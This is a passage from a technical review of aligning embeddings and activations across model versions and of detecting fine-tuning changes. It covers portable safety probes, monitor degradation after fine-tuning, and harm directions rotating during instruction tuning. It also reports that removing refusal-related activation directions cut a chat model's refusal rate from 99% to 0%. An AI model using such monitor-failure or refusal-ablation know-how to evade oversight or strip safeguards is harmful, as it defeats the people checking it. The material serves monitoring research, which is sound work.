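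LY Corporation uses the method in LINE Part Time Jobs, a job-listing service. In *Embedding stabilization for search re-ranking*, Kihara and Yuan report an average similarity of about 0.88 after a week and 0.87 after a month, so here too almost all of the gap appeared within the first week. They fed the embeddings to a model that reorders search results, taking the training and test embeddings from different dates. They measured nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant results are nearer the top. For clicks, it was 0.490 without embeddings, 0.478 with unaligned embeddings and 0.512 with aligned ones. In a live test, revenue rose by 6.5%, but the search screen showed no significant gain. The test also included other changes to help with new listings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment.

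Kihara and Yuan align each day's embeddings with the previous day's aligned embeddings. Zielnicki and Hsiao describe such a chain as exactly equivalent to aligning every run with the first, provided the set of items stays the same. In general, this equivalence also requires each fit to be perfect. Otherwise, the combined daily rotations can differ from the rotation fitted directly between the first and last runs, and errors can build up.

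### Aligning after training or during it

Maystre and colleagues compared Procrustes with several alternatives on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They trained embeddings with eight coordinates on four overlapping six-month windows, each starting a month after the last and holding about 600,000 ratings. The first and last windows had 8,139 films in common. They tried five ways of making the later versions compatible with the first:

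- Procrustes: rotate the new vectors after training.
- Free linear map: fit an unrestricted matrix after training.
- Warm start: begin training from the first version's vectors.
- Added loss: penalise the squared distance from the first version's vectors during training.
- Joint alignment: learn a linear map to the first version together with the new vectors.

The first test used the 5,000 films with the most ratings. For each film, Maystre and colleagues listed the 100 most similar films according to the new version. They then searched the old vectors with the film's aligned new vector and counted how many of those 100 films came back. Searches with unaligned vectors failed, and Procrustes recovered a larger share of the 100 films than any other method.

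The free linear map did worse even though it brings the vectors closer together. A likely reason is that a least-squares map shrinks any direction in the new space that has no counterpart in the old one, which distorts the new version's distances, while a rotation keeps them exactly. Overfitting is unlikely because the map has only 64 entries and thousands of films to fit them on. Byun (2026) similarly argues in *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* that forcing a better new model's vectors to match a weaker old model's can destroy the structure that made the new model better. Byun therefore trains the map with extra penalties for changing the distances and angles between the new vectors.

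In the second test, Maystre and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 19 genres on the old vectors and applied it unchanged to the new ones, as a developer might keep using an old safety probe after an update. They averaged the classifiers' AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random film of the genre above a random film outside it. Procrustes again scored higher than the free linear map, but the three methods that alter training scored higher than both.

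Those three methods also beat classifiers retrained on the new version's own vectors, which have no mismatch to overcome, so the advantage must come from better embeddings. Maystre and colleagues attribute it to the assumptions that these methods build into training. Staying near the first version's vectors may preserve information from older ratings, which remains useful because a film's genre doesn't change. But staying near the old vectors is a disadvantage when looking for unintended changes, because it suppresses some of the movement that the comparison is meant to measure.

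### New queries with old documents

Maystre and colleagues also tested whether a better query model can search documents embedded by another model. They paired seven text-embedding models in all 49 combinations on three search tasks, each with about 164,000 to 226,000 documents. Without alignment, searches across models failed almost completely. With a rotation fitted on 10,000 documents, they worked, and on two of the three tasks a stronger query model could improve the results substantially. The rotation consistently beat an unconstrained linear map when the query model was stronger than the document model, but the unconstrained map sometimes did better when the query model was weaker, perhaps because there was less structure worth preserving.

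A third experiment used models such as CLIP, which embed images and text in one space. Although the two encoders are trained together, their vectors occupy separate regions, which distorts comparisons between image and text documents. Maystre and colleagues tested four models on MixBench, a benchmark whose documents may be images, text or both. Rotating one kind of vector onto the other improved on the raw embeddings. Centring each kind separately had given the best previous results, and rotating before centring gave better ones, so a rotation and a shift can correct different parts of a mismatch.

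Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, tested three ways to map new queries into an old index: a Procrustes rotation, a linear map of rank 64 with a shift, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Vejendla fitted all three maps on 20,000 items embedded by both models, or 2% of each collection, and varied this number only for the network. On news articles, the network needed 5,000 pairs to recover over 97% of the new model's recall, and its recall levelled off at about 16,000 pairs. The table gives the share of the new model's ten nearest items that each map recovered, relative to a full re-encoding.

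| Old model → new model, data | No map | Rotation | Low-rank map | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM → MPNet, news | 65.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniLM → MPNet, encyclopedia entries | 58.9% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| MiniLM → MPNet, emotional messages | 72.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Smaller → larger CLIP, images | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| GloVe → MPNet, news | 21.3% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% |

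In the last row, the old model averages word vectors, while the new one is a transformer. A rotation was not enough there, and even the network lost more than a quarter of the recall.

The high figures are hard to reconcile with other results. Searching an unaligned index should find almost nothing, as Maystre and colleagues observed, yet Vejendla's unaligned queries recovered most of the right items. The maps are also trained to reproduce the old model's query vectors. A perfect map would therefore return the old model's neighbours, so recovering 97% of the new model's neighbours would require the two models to agree almost completely. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement for an upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base. On average, 21.5% of the new model's top ten passages were not among the old model's top fifty.

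Zhao and colleagues tested the same kinds of map on web passages and computer code, using relevance judgments instead of the new model's own neighbours. Their rotation, fitted on 10,000 documents, recovered between 6% and 98% of the new model's recall, with a median of 60%. They argue that a map is worth using only if it beats the old model, which is still available. In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the old model had a recall of 0.834 and the new one 0.881, but new queries rotated into the old space reached only 0.412. Across their upgrades, a map had to recover between 91.9% and 99.2% of the new model's recall just to match the old model. Maps beat the old model in only one of 15 pairs, the upgrade from a small to a large Qwen3 embedding model, and by at most 0.0044. The gains that Maystre and colleagues found may reflect weaker old models, which are easier to beat.

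The rotation was also less dominant in these tests. It was best on three of the ten main text pairs, while a regularised linear map with a shift was best on six. The gap between the two methods was largest for MiniLM and e5-base, where the rotation recovered 6% and the linear map 64%. The shift may explain much of this gap. CKA similarity, which is computed on centred vectors, was about the same for this pair as for MiniLM and bge-base, where the rotation recovered 47%. If the e5-base vectors share a large constant component, an uncentred rotation carries it into every query.

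These tests also show how well Procrustes distance predicts search performance. Across the ten text pairs, the closeness of the fit on held-out documents correlated with the recall of rotated queries at 0.755. The correlation for CKA was almost the same, at 0.754, but fell to −0.186 when Zhao and colleagues added two pairs tested on code. Within one collection, a smaller distance tended to mean better search, but a threshold chosen on one kind of data may not transfer to another.

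### Training the new model to be compatible

An older approach makes compatibility part of training. Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, developed it for face recognition, where a system compares a new photograph with a gallery of stored vectors. They keep the old model's classifier fixed and train the new embedding to work with both classifiers:

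loss = loss with the new classifier + λ · loss with the old classifier.

The number λ sets how much weight compatibility gets. The new vectors don't have to match the old ones individually, as long as the old classifier can still use them to tell people apart.

In the main experiment, the old model was trained on data from half of the people in the training set, and the new model was trained on data from all of them. The scores below are the share of people correctly identified when the false match rate is limited to 1%.

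| Query model | Old gallery | Gallery re-encoded with the query model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| New model, trained independently | 0.0% | 76.9% |
| New model, compatible on the old data | 67.2% | 73.9% |
| New model, compatible on all the data | 70.7% | 74.4% |

Compatible training gained up to 11.4 points without re-encoding the gallery, but lowered the new model's own accuracy by about 2.5 to 3 points. Penalising the distance between new and old vectors scored only 0.5% on the old gallery. Independent training scored 0.0%, which shows that the coordinates differed. Because Shen and colleagues didn't try a fitted rotation, this result doesn't show whether the models had learned different things.

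Compatibility also held across a chain of three versions. The third model, trained to be compatible only with the second, scored 36.1% on the first model's gallery, compared with 22.6% for the first model itself. The method failed when the new model's vectors could not have negative coordinates, and in one case when the two models used very different training losses.

### Groups of items hidden by the average

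These experiments all measure whether a new model can replace the old one. A model can meet that requirement and still represent a few kinds of item very differently, because such a change may have little effect on average recall. Average Procrustes distance has the same limitation.

Vejendla found some signs of such clustering. The queries that the small network failed to recover tended to involve rare names or documents on the border between two topics, such as articles about the business of sport. In another experiment, Vejendla applied a simple linear change to half the categories of an encyclopedia and a complicated nonlinear one to the rest. A single network recovered 85% of the recall on average. If it recovered all of the recall on the simple half, it recovered only 70% on the other. Training a separate network for each half raised the average to 94%.

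The second network improves search but removes evidence of unintended changes, because it learns to correct the distortion that set those categories apart. A rotation can correct less of this distortion, so its failures are more informative. Yang and Cao warn in *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation* that learned maps between embedding models become unreliable on inputs unlike those used to fit them, so an unfamiliar topic can score badly even if its representation hasn't changed. An operator could fit the rotation on a broad sample of documents, report recall separately for each topic, and compare the lowest scores with those the same topics get when aligning two runs trained on the same data.

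## Describing each input by its similarity to anchors

A Procrustes fit uses anchors to find the rotation between two versions. Anchors can also make the rotation unnecessary. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace each activation with a list of its similarities to a fixed set of anchors. If the anchors' activations are a₁, …, a_k, the relative representation of an activation x is

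r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_k)),

where cos is the cosine similarity. One computes the lists separately in each version, using that version's own activations for the same anchor inputs. The tenth number is then always the similarity to the tenth anchor, so the lists are comparable even if the two networks have different widths.

### What the list keeps and what it loses

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third input is at (1, 1). The table shows how several changes affect the third input's list.

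| Change | Anchors | Third input | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Everything makes a quarter turn | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Everything shifts by (1, 0) | (2, 0), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.89, 0.95 |
| The first coordinate doubles | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.89, 0.45 |
| Only the third input grows, to three times its length | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 3) | 0.71, 0.71 |
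| Quarter turn, and the third input also moves | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.2) | 0.20, 0.98 |

A rotation keeps all angles, so it leaves the list of cosines unchanged, but a shift or an uneven stretch changes it. Moschella and colleagues point out this sensitivity to shifts and rely on the normalisation inside networks to keep activations roughly centred. One can also subtract the average activation first, but this hides shifts shared by all inputs, as it does in a Procrustes fit.

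The last row shows the change that the Procrustes example was meant to find. Finding it here requires no fitting, so the third input's movement can't spread to the other two. If an anchor moves instead, only that anchor's entry changes in each list, so an entry that changes for nearly all inputs suggests that its anchor has moved.

In the fifth row, the input has tripled in length but its list is the same, whereas a Procrustes comparison would show a large distance. Depending on the anchors, the list can also miss changes in direction. In three dimensions, with anchors along the first two axes, the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both have the list (0.58, 0.58), so moving from one to the other doesn't change the list. In general, the list determines only the part of an input's direction that lies in the space spanned by the anchors. With 300 anchors in a layer of 4,096 coordinates, that space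 has at most 300 dimensions.

If the anchors span the whole space and all cosines match between two versions, including those between anchors, then the two versions' vectors differ only by a rotation and by their lengths. Procrustes and anchor alignment therefore have the same criterion for a perfect match, but they measure imperfect matches differently.

### Lists and fitted maps compared

Moschella and colleagues first tested the lists on about 20,000 English words from two sets of embeddings, FastText and word2vec, trained on different text. With 300 random words as anchors, the average cosine similarity between a word's two representations rose from 0.01 to 0.86. The increase is hard to interpret because lists of mostly positive numbers are similar even for unrelated words. But a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself, which this general similarity wouldn't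 explain. Only about half of the ten nearest neighbours were the same.

They also trained classifiers on one network's lists and applied them unchanged to another's. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted by type, classifiers swapped between four language models scored 21 out of 100 with ordinary activations and 76 with relative representations. Classifiers tested on their own model's lists scored 88.

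Some of the same researchers later found that fitting a map worked better than relative representations. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) used the anchors to estimate a direct map between two networks, either a rotation or something less constrained. They swapped linear classifiers between pretrained networks and averaged the accuracy over all pairs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 0.93 with the rotation, 0.80 with relative representations and 0.95 without a swap. On TREC, the corresponding figures were 0.79, 0.36 and 0.87. Relative representations scored much lower on TREC than in the earlier paper, which shows how strongly such results depend on the choice of models and classifiers.

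The loss of vector length explains little of that gap, since the rotation still scored 0.77 on TREC after Maiorca and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. A more likely cause is that transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so all the cosines are close together and carry little information.

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, try to correct this. Their anchors are learned weighted averages of many inputs, and they replace the cosine with

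(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance matrix. They tested this on product reviews, using a classifier of positive and negative reviews trained on a German language model's lists. Applied to a French model, it scored 67 with random anchors and cosines, and 90 to 92 with the new method. A classifier trained directly on the French model's activations scored 94.

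The new measure ignores shifts and, apart from estimation error, every invertible linear map. This helps a classifier transfer but would make changes harder to detect. If fine-tuning doubled the activations along one direction, the covariance matrix would cancel the doubling and the list of similarities wouldn't change. Kornblith and colleagues' objection to similarity scores that ignore all invertible linear maps also applies here.

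### Carrying a monitor from one language model to another

A probe that takes relative representations as input could in principle monitor a model it was never trained on. Bakker and Louizos (2026) test this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They use the angle in radians instead of its cosine. Before measuring angles, they join the residual-stream activations from all layers into one vector, so they don't need to decide which layers correspond. For Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers into 300 or 600 angles.

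Joining the layers amounts to taking a weighted sum of the cosines at each layer. If g and b are the joined vectors of an input and an anchor, and h_ℓ and a_ℓ are their parts at layer ℓ, then

cos(g, b) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · cos(h_ℓ, a_ℓ), with w_ℓ = ‖h_ℓ‖·‖a_ℓ‖ / (‖g‖·‖b‖).

Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers first, so those with the largest activations count the most. A change confined to a layer with small activations would barely affect the list.

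They trained linear probes for three kinds of task. On multiple-choice questions, with 300 anchors, the probes predicted which option the model would choose or which was correct. For safety monitoring, with 600 anchors, they predicted whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, would label the model's response as unsafe. For mathematics, with 300 anchors, the probes used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. The first two tasks used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and the mathematics task used four from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families.

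The table gives AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance level. "Standard" probes read one layer's activations directly. "Transferred" is the average over probes trained on the other models. "Selected" uses only the probe that did best on the remaining source models, chosen without labels from the target model.

| Task | Standard, same model | Anchored, same model | Anchored, transferred | Anchored, selected |
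|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 89.4 | 89.1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| Correct option, MMLU | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails prompts | 96.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat prompts | 88.6 | 87.5 | 81.6 | 83.6 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 75.2 | 78.0 |

Within one model, a few hundred angles carried about as much usable information as the activations themselves. Between models, the selected probes kept 85% of the same-model score above chance on the safety tasks, 88% on mathematics, and 91% or more on multiple-choice questions. These averages include TruthfulQA, where even the selected probes kept only about 59%. The results are also less impressive at the thresholds a monitor might use. When allowed to flag 10% of the safe responses to BeaverTails prompts, an anchored probe caught 82% of the unsafe ones in the model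 it was trained on, while a selected probe from another model caught 64%.

Most of the loss on TruthfulQA came from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Probes trained on the other five models averaged an AUROC of 46.4 on it, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, choosing the correct option of two 55.8% of the time. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the performance of probes transferred to it was 0.976.

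This pattern may have arisen because probes trained to find the correct option learned to detect the model's choice instead. An accurate model nearly always chooses the correct option, but a probe that detects the choice would fail on a model that often chooses wrongly. Probes trained to detect the model's own choice transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 97. Testing the transferred correct-option probes only on questions that the target model got wrong would show whether this happened.

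A probe can fail to transfer even when the new model contains the information it was trained to detect. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that was in neither group, the selected mathematics probe scored 52.4, while one trained on that model scored 78.7. So if an old monitor stops working after an update, the new version may still represent the monitored property, but differently.

### Probes after safety fine-tuning

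Bakker and Louizos also tested whether anchored probes still work after the same model is updated. They used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests. They trained probes on the original Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to tell the two kinds apart, using 315 of the prompts as both training data and anchors. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that quantizes the base model, on 256 or 512 other examples, half of which taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. After fine-tuning, they tested the probes on the remaining 135 prompts.

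Here the joined vector combined only six of the layers. The single-layer probe figures are averages over the same six. Each range below gives the AUROC points lost across four settings (two methods and two amounts of data).

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Anchored, single layer, old anchor activations | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
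| Anchored, single layer, new anchor activations | 2.6 to 7.6 | 3.3 to 6.7 |
| Anchored, six layers joined, old anchor activations | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| Anchored, six layers joined, new anchor activations | 3.2 to 6.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 |

The joined anchored probes lost far less AUROC than the standard ones, but they use anchors and also read six layers at once. The experiment has no standard probe on the six joined layers, so it can't separate the two effects. With old anchor activations, the single-layer anchored probes did better than the standard ones on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, which suggests that joining the layers accounts for much of the advantage. The joined probes also started at an AUROC above 99, and a probe that separates the two kinds of prompt by a wide margin can tolerate some movement before its AUROC falls.

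In their main test, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchor activations from the original model, so a rotation of the new model's activations would change the similarities. In the two-dimensional example, if a rotation moves the third input to (−1, 1) while the anchors stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), its similarities change from (0.71, 0.71) to (−0.71, 0.71). The main test therefore does not measure the benefit of ignoring rotations.

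A fairer test of that benefit compares standard probes with single-layer anchored probes that use the updated model's anchor activations. The anchored probes lost less in all eight settings, by 1.4 to 5.7 points. The evidence that relative coordinates themselves help is modest because the settings share models and data, and some of the differences are within the noise. For the joined probes, though, using the updated model's anchor activations increased the loss in six of the eight settings, in some cases only slightly.

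### A stable monitor may be a poor detector

A monitor should keep working when harmless fine-tuning rearranges the activations, so it benefits from coordinates that such changes don't affect. But a detector of unintended changes can't find a change that leaves its coordinates the same. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) points out that when rotations don't affect the coordinates, the missed changes can include a complete reorganisation of what a layer's individual neurons respond to.

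A probe on the joined anchored coordinates can keep working after fine-tuning either because the coordinates hardly changed or because they changed a lot in directions the probe doesn't use. Only the first would make the coordinates bad at detecting change. Bakker and Louizos report how well the probes worked after fine-tuning but not how much the coordinates changed, so their results don't show whether the coordinates are insensitive to fine-tuning. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same even if every score rose by the same amount.

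None of these studies measures both a monitor's stability and the sensitivity of its coordinates on the same update. Moschella and colleagues came closest to testing sensitivity. They trained about 2,000 networks to classify the papers in a citation graph and compared each network's lists with those of an accurate reference network. As a network trained, its similarity to the reference rose with its accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.955 after excluding networks that never reached 50% accuracy. Relative representations therefore reflect the difference between a half-trained network and a good one, but they might miss a change that affects only a few kinds of input.

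The evidence is weaker for differences between good models. Bakker and Louizos compared the distances between anchors in pairs of language models and checked whether the safety probes transferred better when those distances agreed more closely. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and seed, the rank correlation between this agreement and the transferred probes' AUROC was only 0.15, and its 95% interval included zero. They conclude that no single measure of this kind reliably predicts whether a probe will transfer. They compared different models, so the result might not be the same for two versions of one model.

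The number of anchors may also involve a trade-off. On most of the multiple-choice tasks, probes with 100 anchors transferred about as well as probes with 400. In a larger test on MMLU, 1,000 anchors did slightly worse than 300. A monitor can use few anchors because its probe needs only the directions that encode one known property. Nobody knows in advance which directions an unintended change will affect, so a detector probably needs many more anchors, drawn from many kinds of input.

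Researchers could test the trade-off directly by fine-tuning a model to treat one known kind of input differently. They could then measure how much worse an anchored probe for an unrelated property performs, and whether the similarity lists change more for the affected inputs than for the others. Computing the lists with both old and new anchor activations would help identify the kind of change. A rotation of the whole layer alters only the lists based on the old anchors, while a change in the angles between inputs and anchors also alters the lists based on the new ones.

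## Measured differences between a model and its fine-tuned version

Fitting a rotation is optional for a fine-tuned model because it starts in its parent's coordinates. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) compared different models of the same width and found extremely low cosine similarities between their activations, even though their CKA scores, which ignore rotations, were high. But during fine-tuning, a model's activations stayed close to the pretrained ones. Fitting a rotation to a fine-tuned model may therefore do little except remove part of the change to be detected.

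### What the fit removes

Let X hold the parent's centred activations and Y the tuned model's. Expanding both squared distances gives

‖X − Y‖² = ‖XQ − Y‖² + 2[(σ₁ + … + σ_d) − tr(XᵀY)],

where Q is the fitted rotation and the σs are the singular values of XᵀY. The left side is the raw squared difference. On the right, the first term is the difference that remains after the fit, and the second is the part that the fit removes. *PEFT-Arena* includes a related quantity, "Procrustes improvement", among its controls.

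Evaluators should report the difference before and after the Procrustes fit. Fine-tuning also produced the part that the fit removes, so that part counts as change. If the difference is large before the fit but small after it, fine-tuning mostly rotated the activations together. If it is still large after the fit, the distances between the activations for different inputs changed.

The size of the rotation, ‖Q − I‖, is also worth reporting, but the ordinary fit is arbitrary in directions that the anchors hardly use. For a fine-tuned model, one can instead look for the rotation that minimises

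‖XQ − Y‖² + λ‖Q − I‖²

with a small positive λ. The solution has the same form as before, except that one decomposes XᵀY + λI instead of XᵀY. Directions that neither version uses then stay where they were.

Even so, a small overall rotation can include a large turn in a single direction. Representations in Google's Gemma-3 1B have 1,152 coordinates, so a random rotation would have a size of about 48. Rotating only one plane by 73° gives a size of just 1.7. A direction that matters for safety did turn that far in this model, as described below.

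*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures rotation in the weights instead. It takes the leading singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning and averages the angles between the two subspaces they span. This method needs no anchors, but it can't show which kinds of input the change affects.

### Where in the network the change occurs

Billa made the broadest measurements, fine-tuning 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters in 240 runs. Most were transformers, but one was a recurrent network and another was a related design, a state-space model. Billa measured Procrustes distance and CKA at seven depths, from a tenth of the way through the network to the last layer, and fitted a straight line to each profile of change across depth. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, the slope was positive, meaning that change tended to increase towards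 the output.

Later layers are closer to the loss and tend to receive larger updates, which might explain the pattern by itself. To test this, Billa ran an "equal-step" control that rescaled each layer's update after every optimiser step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction.

The table gives Procrustes distances, which range from 0 to about 1.41. The first three pairs of rows are for models whose original kind of training was continued on Wikipedia sentences. SimCSE is a contrastive objective, which trains a model to produce similar vectors when it processes the same sentence twice and dissimilar vectors for different sentences.

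| Model and objective | Updates | 10% depth | 40% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hidden words | Standard | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| | Equal-step | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 medium, next word | Standard | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| | Equal-step | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.07 |
| Pythia-160m, next word | Standard | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| | Equal-step | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
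| Pythia-160m, SimCSE | Standard | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
| | Equal-step | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.08 |

The slope remained after the control for BERT and GPT-2 on these objectives, so larger updates near the output can't fully explain it in those models. It vanished for Pythia. Billa links this difference to the design of the layers. In BERT, GPT-2 and OPT, the attention step feeds into the next step of the same layer, and 10 of 12 slopes stayed positive. Pythia and CodeGen compute both steps from the same input, and only two of their eight slopes stayed clearly positive. But the distinction may not hold in larger models. Pythia's equal-step slope for next-word prediction was zero at 160 million parameters but 0.265 at 1.4 billion.

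Besides changing the balance between layers, the control often produces distances in the table several times larger than those from standard training, even though Billa chose the step size to produce about the same total change. For SimCSE, the equal-step distances exceed 1 at every depth, which leaves little room for a slope. A slope that remains under the control is therefore good evidence of a real depth pattern. If a slope disappears, it may have come from the update sizes, or the stronger training may have hidden a real pattern.

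A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that the last layer changes most. When Billa trained Pythia with SimCSE in the standard way, the middle layers changed about twice as much as the last one, but the fitted line still rose because the earliest layer barely changed. An evaluator who measured only the last layer would miss most of the change in this run.

The distances matter more than the slopes for detecting unintended changes. A single pass over ordinary Wikipedia sentences, with the pretraining objective, moved the last layer by 0.28 in Pythia and 0.80 in GPT-2. No single threshold could separate harmless from harmful fine-tuning in both models, so each model and layer needs its own no-change control. One seed may not be enough for that control, because the standard deviation of Pythia's slope over three seeds was 0.007 for next-word prediction but 0.136 for SimCSE.

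Billa's experiments did not include instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Procrustes distance and CKA ignore rotations, so these results don't show how much the activations rotated.

### How far one direction turns

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, directly measured how much a single direction turns between versions of a model. For each model, Llorente-Saguer averaged the activations for 100 harmful requests and for 100 benign ones, and took the direction from the benign average to the harmful one. The dot product of a new prompt's activation with this direction is the prompt's harm score. The main experiment used small models from four families, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version.

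The table shows the angle between the two versions' directions and the results of using the base model's direction to score prompts in the tuned model. In each pair of numbers, the first comes from the tuned model's own direction and the second from the base model's. The last column is the share of harmful prompts flagged at a threshold that flags 1% of benign ones.

| Family | Angle | AUROC: own → base | Harmful prompts caught: own → base |
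|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 → 0.988 | 82% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 → 0.973 | 64% → 60% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 → 0.978 | 83% → 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 → 0.922 | 75% → 18% |

Unrelated directions in spaces this large are nearly perpendicular, so even 73° is far from chance. The cosine of the angle is the share of the gap between the harmful and benign averages that the old direction still captures, which is 78% for Llama and 29% for Gemma. Gemma's AUROC is still fairly high at 0.922, but the share of harmful prompts caught fell by more than three quarters. These figures assume the threshold is reset for the tuned model, and a monitor that kept its old threshold could do better or worse.

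The instruction-tuned Gemma's own direction still separates harmful from benign requests well, but it differs from the base model's. Either the whole layer rotated, or this one direction moved relative to the rest of the layer. Fitting a rotation only on unrelated prompts could distinguish these explanations, but Llorente-Saguer did not fit a rotation. If it mapped the base model's harm direction onto the tuned model's, the whole layer would have rotated. If it didn't, instruction tuning would have changed how harmful requests relate to other inputs, which is more interesting to someone looking for unintended changes.

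The rotation angle seems consistent within one model family. In four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, it was always between 16° and 18°. The reason Gemma-3 differs so much is unknown.

Angles like these are meaningful only if the evaluator records both versions' activations the same way. Llorente-Saguer also compared two recording methods within the same instruction-tuned models. One takes the highest value of each coordinate over the tokens of the request, and the other takes the activation at the last token before the answer. The two methods' harm directions both separated harmful from benign prompts well, but they were about 73° apart on average, which is as far as Gemma's harm direction moved during instruction tuning. The comparison of base and tuned models used one method and the same unformatted text throughout, so a difference in recording method can't explain the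 Gemma result.

### The chat template as a hidden difference

Many comparisons of base and tuned models change the input as well as the model. Developers train chat models on text in a fixed format, the chat template, which puts special markers around each turn of the conversation. Base models usually run on plain text. If each version gets its usual format, the difference between their activations mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the markers.

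In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured this confound on three pairs of base and chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nakamura put the differences for 200 harmful requests into a matrix, one column per request, and computed its effective rank, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that account for 95% of the sum of its squared entries. Applying the same template to both versions cut the effective rank by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen, so at least half of the apparent complexity of the change came from formatting.

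Matching the template did not isolate the part of the change specific to harmful requests. Nakamura compared the main direction of each matrix with the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. This is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on benign ones in the chat model, and removing it largely stops the model from refusing. To recover this direction, Nakamura used a difference-in-differences, a method common in economics:

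1. Choose a set of harmful requests and a control set of benign questions.
2. Run both sets through both versions, with the same template everywhere.
3. For each prompt, subtract the base model's activation from the chat model's.
4. Average these differences over the control prompts. This estimates the shift that fine-tuning causes on any prompt.
5. Subtract that average from the difference for each harmful request.
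6. Apply a singular value decomposition to the result and take the leading direction.

| Pair | Effective rank: usual formats → same template | Cosine with refusal direction: same template → difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 → 12 | 0.34 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 → 17 | 0.39 → 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 → 16 | 0.18 → 0.50 |

This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the algebra partly guarantees it. The average of the corrected differences equals

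(chat model: harmful − benign) − (base model: harmful − benign),

where each bracket is a difference between average activations. The first bracket is the refusal direction itself. The cosine falls below 1 partly because the base model already distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, and the correction removes that distinction.

Nakamura obtained more independent evidence by removing the three leading directions of the same-template difference from the chat models' activations in a band of middle layers. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions changed the rate by at most three percentage points. The measured differences therefore contain directions that affect refusal, though this is much clearer in Gemma than in Llama.

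The correction also assumes that general chat training shifts harmful requests and benign questions equally. If it affects commands differently from questions, for example, the corrected result still includes that difference. Control prompts should therefore match the target prompts in length and grammatical form as well as format.

When Nakamura subtracted the average difference over the harmful requests, the effective rank rose from between 12 and 17 to between 76 and 80, so most of the measured change was a single shift shared by those requests. If all the anchors in a Procrustes comparison were harmful requests, centring would remove this shift. Including benign anchors preserves any difference between the two groups' shifts.

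### Old features in new contexts

Sparse autoencoders show the change in more detail. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Switching from pretraining text to chat text raised the share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%, so the base models' features still described the chat models fairly well.

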